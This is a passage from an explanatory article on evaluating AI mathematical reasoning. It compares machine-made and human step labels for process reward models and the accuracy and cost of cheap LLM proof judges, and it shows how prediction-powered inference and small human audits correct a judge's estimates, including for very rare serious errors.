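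They also softened the labels of the two steps before the apparent error, because the true error often lies slightly earlier. Together, the changes raised a reward model's ProcessBench score from 19.9 to 59.1. Their reward model, trained on about 200,000 machine-labelled solutions, beat one trained on PRM800K. But for problems the model usually solves, the method assumes that every step of a solution with the right answer is correct, because checking each step would take too much computation. That assumption is fair for easy problems but would be a bad one for the hardest part of ProcessBench, where annotators found errors in half of the solutions with right answers.

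Without such corrections, human labels were clearly better at teaching a model to find errors. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on three kinds of label and tested them on ProcessBench:

| Source of labels | Training examples | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 860,000 | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 |
| Automatic judge | 860,000 | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 |
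| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |

The first two rows use the same solutions, so the difference between them comes from the labels. A different model wrote the solutions in the third row, which could also affect its results. Still, the reward model trained on human labels did best on the two olympiad sets as well, even though those labels covered only MATH problems.

The ranking changed when Zhang and colleagues used the reward models to pick the best of eight solutions. Monte Carlo labels then came first, with 65.9% correct answers, compared with 64.9% for human labels. Majority voting beat both, with 66.2%. This test scores only the final answer, so it favours labels that measure the chance of reaching a correct one. A developer who looked only at this test could conclude that human labels add nothing.

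Requiring two imperfect methods to agree removes some of the noise. Zhang and colleagues kept only solutions for which the Monte Carlo labels and a judge model located the error at the same step. About 40% of solutions passed, and a reward model trained on them did about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment* (Gan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar filter to reasoning about faulty programs. The two methods marked similar shares of steps as good, 56% and 53%, but agreed on every step in only 23,100 of 55,200 solutions. With three steps per solution, and assuming disagreements were independent, the methods differed on about a quarter of steps.

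Monte Carlo labelling also depends on a known final answer, as Yang and colleagues point out, so a developer who wants labels for proofs has to use a judge.

### Cheap judges of proofs

Judging proofs by machine has become very cheap. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, tested judges on IMO-GradingBench, the set of 1,000 human-graded olympiad solutions. Each judge read the problem, a reference solution and the proof, then gave a mark of 0, 1, 6 or 7. A proof passed with at least 6 points. These are the results for 200 proofs, at the prices of May 2026:

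| Judge | Same verdict as the human grader | Kappa | Cost of 200 verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.5% | 0.72 | $0.32 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86.0% | 0.66 | $0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.5% | 0.68 | $32.45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.0% | 0.66 | $7.07 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 79.5% | 0.57 | $0.71 |
| Failing every proof | 71.5% | 0 | $0 |

The two best cheap models, both open-weight, matched the frontier models at 1% to 10% of the cost. The sample is too small to rank the top models. On all 1,000 proofs, DeepSeek's model scored 87.3% and GPT-OSS-120B scored 84.2%. The frontier models were still better at ranking proofs by quality, which matters when a pass/fail verdict isn't enough.

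The reference solution probably accounts for much of the cheap models' accuracy. Grayzel cites a study in which judges had no reference solution, and the cheap models were about 10% less accurate than the frontier ones. The gap between models is also larger when they label individual steps. Pandit and colleagues report that GPT-OSS-120B scored 74.6 on Hard2Verify for labelling every step, compared with 85.8 for GPT-5. Weaker judges accepted nearly every step. The two summary scores for Llama-3.3-70B imply that it accepted about 98% of the correct steps and caught only 10% of the wrong ones.

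Grayzel also combined three cheap judges. When all three had to accept a proof, 85.5% of the accepted proofs had also passed the human grader, so about one in seven was wrongly accepted. With a majority vote, one in four was wrongly accepted, but the judges accepted 91% of the good proofs instead of 78%. These figures treat the human grades as correct, though the audit by Huang and colleagues showed that some of them are wrong.

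These figures depend on the share of proofs that are good, which was about a third here. The unanimous rule passed roughly 7% of the bad proofs. If it kept the same rates on harder problems, where only 5 in 100 proofs are good, it would pass about 4 good proofs and 6 or 7 bad ones, so most of the proofs it passed would be bad. A judge that works well on olympiad problems can therefore mislead someone who uses it to search for rare successes, even if it judges good and bad proofs as accurately as before.

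### Checking a judge on too few rows

Before using machine labels, researchers usually have people check a sample. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) describes one such check that went wrong and a larger one that revealed the problem. Jia and Mu put an error into one step of a model's correct solution, removed the steps after it and had the model continue. A rule and a judge model then sorted the continuations by whether they silently ignored the error, openly corrected it or followed it to a wrong answer.

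In a pilot, one person labelled 200 continuations. The judge agreed with this person on 91% of the 23 rows from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. All 23 came from an easy group, and the judge had labelled none of them as an open correction. Even if they had been a random sample, the true agreement could have been as low as 72%. The bigger problem was that the difficult cases were missing, which a margin of error does not account for.

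In the second study, two people independently labelled 500 other continuations. On BIG-Bench Hard, the machine labels matched theirs only 61.6% of the time, though the rate for ordinary rows is probably higher because Jia and Mu deliberately included many disputed cases. Only the figure for the small group fell sharply from the pilot. Overall agreement was almost unchanged, at 73.8% in the pilot and 73.9% in the larger study on rows that the judge had decided.

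The larger study also showed what kinds of mistake the machine labels contained. The two annotators agreed with each other 97.4% of the time, so vague definitions can't explain much of the mismatch between their labels and the machine labels. Of 119 continuations with the machine label "open correction", the annotators read 86 as silently ignoring the error. In a sample of 35 BIG-Bench Hard continuations machine-labeled as following the error to a wrong answer, 14 had reached the right answer. In most such cases, the program that extracted answers had picked up a stray letter "A" from the text. Among 25 randomly chosen rows from the same collection, 11 were machine-labeled as following the error to a wrong answer, while the annotators gave 6 that label.

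Overall agreement can hide poor agreement on the type of step that matters most. In *PRO-Step* (Kim, Lee and Kim, 2026), a model labelled 109,664 steps from a system that answers questions using searches. The research team checked 50 solutions, or about 175 steps, and agreed with 84% of the labels. A second model then relabelled 500 steps, and its agreement with the first gave an overall kappa of 0.61. Kappa was 0.82 for final answers and 0.52 for searches, but only 0.12 for reasoning steps, barely better than chance. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the subjectivity of judging whether a thought adds useful information. The low agreement did little harm in their project because reasoning made up only 0.5% of the steps. Someone who relied on the 84% figure and used the same model to label mathematical reasoning could get much worse labels than expected.

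The second audit compares one model with another, so it can't reveal errors that both make. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports a similar weakness in its own tests of code quality. Human experts scored only 15 of the 54 items, and a model calibrated on those experts labelled the rest.

If a machine judge is right about 90% of the time, people need to label only 140 randomly chosen steps to measure its accuracy to within 5 percentage points. Measuring accuracy separately for each kind of step takes about that many labels per kind. The checkers should label the steps before they see the machine's labels. Gan and colleagues' reviewers instead inspected 450 existing labels and corrected 46, or about 10%. The true error rate could be higher if the reviewers let doubtful labels stand.

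### Correcting the judge's average

Once people have labelled a random sample, organisers can use it to correct a judge's average, even if they never find out which of its other labels are wrong. The method, prediction-powered inference, estimates a model's true score as

θ = (1/N) Σ judgeᵢ + (1/n) Σ (humanⱼ − judgeⱼ).

The first term is the judge's average label over N solutions that only the judge has labeled. The second is the average difference between the human and judge labels on n solutions that both have labeled. Each label is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.

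Suppose a judge passes 7,000 of 10,000 solutions. Experts then read another 200, chosen at random. The judge passes 144 of these, but the experts reject 24 of the 144 and accept 8 that the judge failed. The correction is (8 − 24)/200 = −0.08, so the estimate is 0.70 − 0.08 = 0.62, or 62%. The experts' labels alone would give 128/200 = 64%. The combined estimate is lower because the judge passed 72% of the small sample but only 70% of the large one, which suggests that the experts' sample was slightly better than average by chance.

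The variance is

Var(judge)/N + Var(human − judge)/n.

With these numbers, the margin of error is 5.5 percentage points, compared with 6.7 for the experts' labels alone. This is about as precise as using 290 expert labels alone instead of 200. Giving the judge's contribution the best weight, here about two thirds, raises the equivalent to about 340. The 10,000 added labels are therefore useful, but they replace far fewer expert labels than their number might suggest.

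Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that the saving has a hard limit. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones, the human labels can be worth at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

times their number, no matter how many solutions the judge reads. And if the judge agrees with the truth no more often than the evaluated model succeeds at its task, ρ² can't exceed ½. The judge can then at best double the value of the human labels.

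A judge that usually agrees with the truth may not reduce the number of human labels needed. Suppose a model gets 95 of 100 tasks right and the judge makes 5 mistakes. In the best case, the judge catches all 5 failures and wrongly flags 5 successes, and the human labels are as useful as 1.9 times as many labels without the judge. In the worst case, the judge marks every task as correct. It still agrees with the truth 95% of the time, but its verdicts contain no information, so just as many human labels are needed.

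The theorem assumes yes-or-no scores, human labels on a uniformly random sample and an estimate that is right on average. It applies when the evaluated model is at least as good at its task as the judge is at judging. When judging is much easier than solving the task, using a judge can save more human labels. In Dorner and colleagues' experiments with multiple-choice questions and chatbot comparisons, yes-or-no judges reduced the number of human labels needed by more than a factor of two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B.

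The theorem's condition doesn't hold for Olympiad proofs graded with a reference solution, because the judges are right far more often than the proofs are, but the gain is still modest. Grayzel's figures for DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the full benchmark imply a correlation of about 0.72, and therefore a factor of about 2.1. With a judge that gives the human verdict 87% of the time, 200 human grades are as informative as at most about 410 would be without it.

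Without human correction, the judge's mistakes can put models in the wrong order. Dorner and colleagues show that 99% agreement with the truth alone guarantees the right order only for models more than 2 percentage points apart. At 85% agreement, the gap must be more than 30 points. These are worst cases, but a judge can easily be stricter with one model's style than another's, so organisers need fresh human labels for each new model.

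*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead includes the judge's true- and false-positive rates in the estimate. The judge above passes 94% of good solutions (120 of 128) and 33% of bad ones (24 of 72). In the simplest version of this method, its 70% pass rate implies a true score of about 61%. This is close to the 62% from the other method, and it also depends on rates measured on 200 expert labels.

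### Errors rarer than one in 10,000

All these methods work best for errors that are fairly common. Suppose a developer wants to show with 95% confidence that serious errors occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 solutions. Annotators would have to read about 30,000 solutions without finding a serious error, because if the rate were exactly 1 in 10,000, the chance of that would be 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. At Hard2Verify's 2.55 hours per solution, this would take 76,500 hours, or about 38 years of full-time work for one person.

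Experts must also find no serious errors in any of the 30,000 reviews. If they find one, they need about 47,000 reviews to support the same claim. If they catch only 80% of serious errors, finding none in 30,000 reviews shows only that the rate is below 1 in 8,000. The calculation doesn't account for flaws that every expert misses. Finding no errors in 200 solutions, the size of Hard2Verify, would show only that errors are rarer than about 1 in 67.

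A judge model could first select suspicious solutions for experts to review. If 100 of a million solutions contain a serious error, a judge that catches all 100 but also flags 5% of the sound solutions would raise about 50,000 false alarms, or 500 for every real error. Experts would have to read for nearly 1,300 hours, on average, to find each error. Requiring a second judge to agree would cut the false alarms to 25 per real error if the judges' mistakes were independent, but two models often flag the same unusual but valid step.

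Prediction-powered inference hardly helps here. With errors at a rate of 1 in 10,000, the squared correlation between this judge's verdicts and the human labels is about 0.002, so the method helps only as much as adding 0.2% more human labels. Using the judge to select which solutions experts read helps much more. Among 30,000 solutions, it would flag about 1,500, which experts could read in about 3,800 hours, compared with 76,500 hours for the full set.

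The judge reduces the number of expert reviews needed only if it misses almost no serious errors. Measuring how many it misses requires a collection of real ones, but they are so rare that organisers have hardly any. Organisers can plant errors instead. If a judge catches 59 out of 59, they can be 95% confident that it catches at least 95% of errors of that kind. It is much harder to know whether the model's own errors are of the same kind. An organiser who doesn't want to rely on the judge has to have experts review unflagged solutions too, and it takes another 30,000 reviews, all finding no errors, to establish that fewer than 1 in 10,000 of those solutions are faulty.
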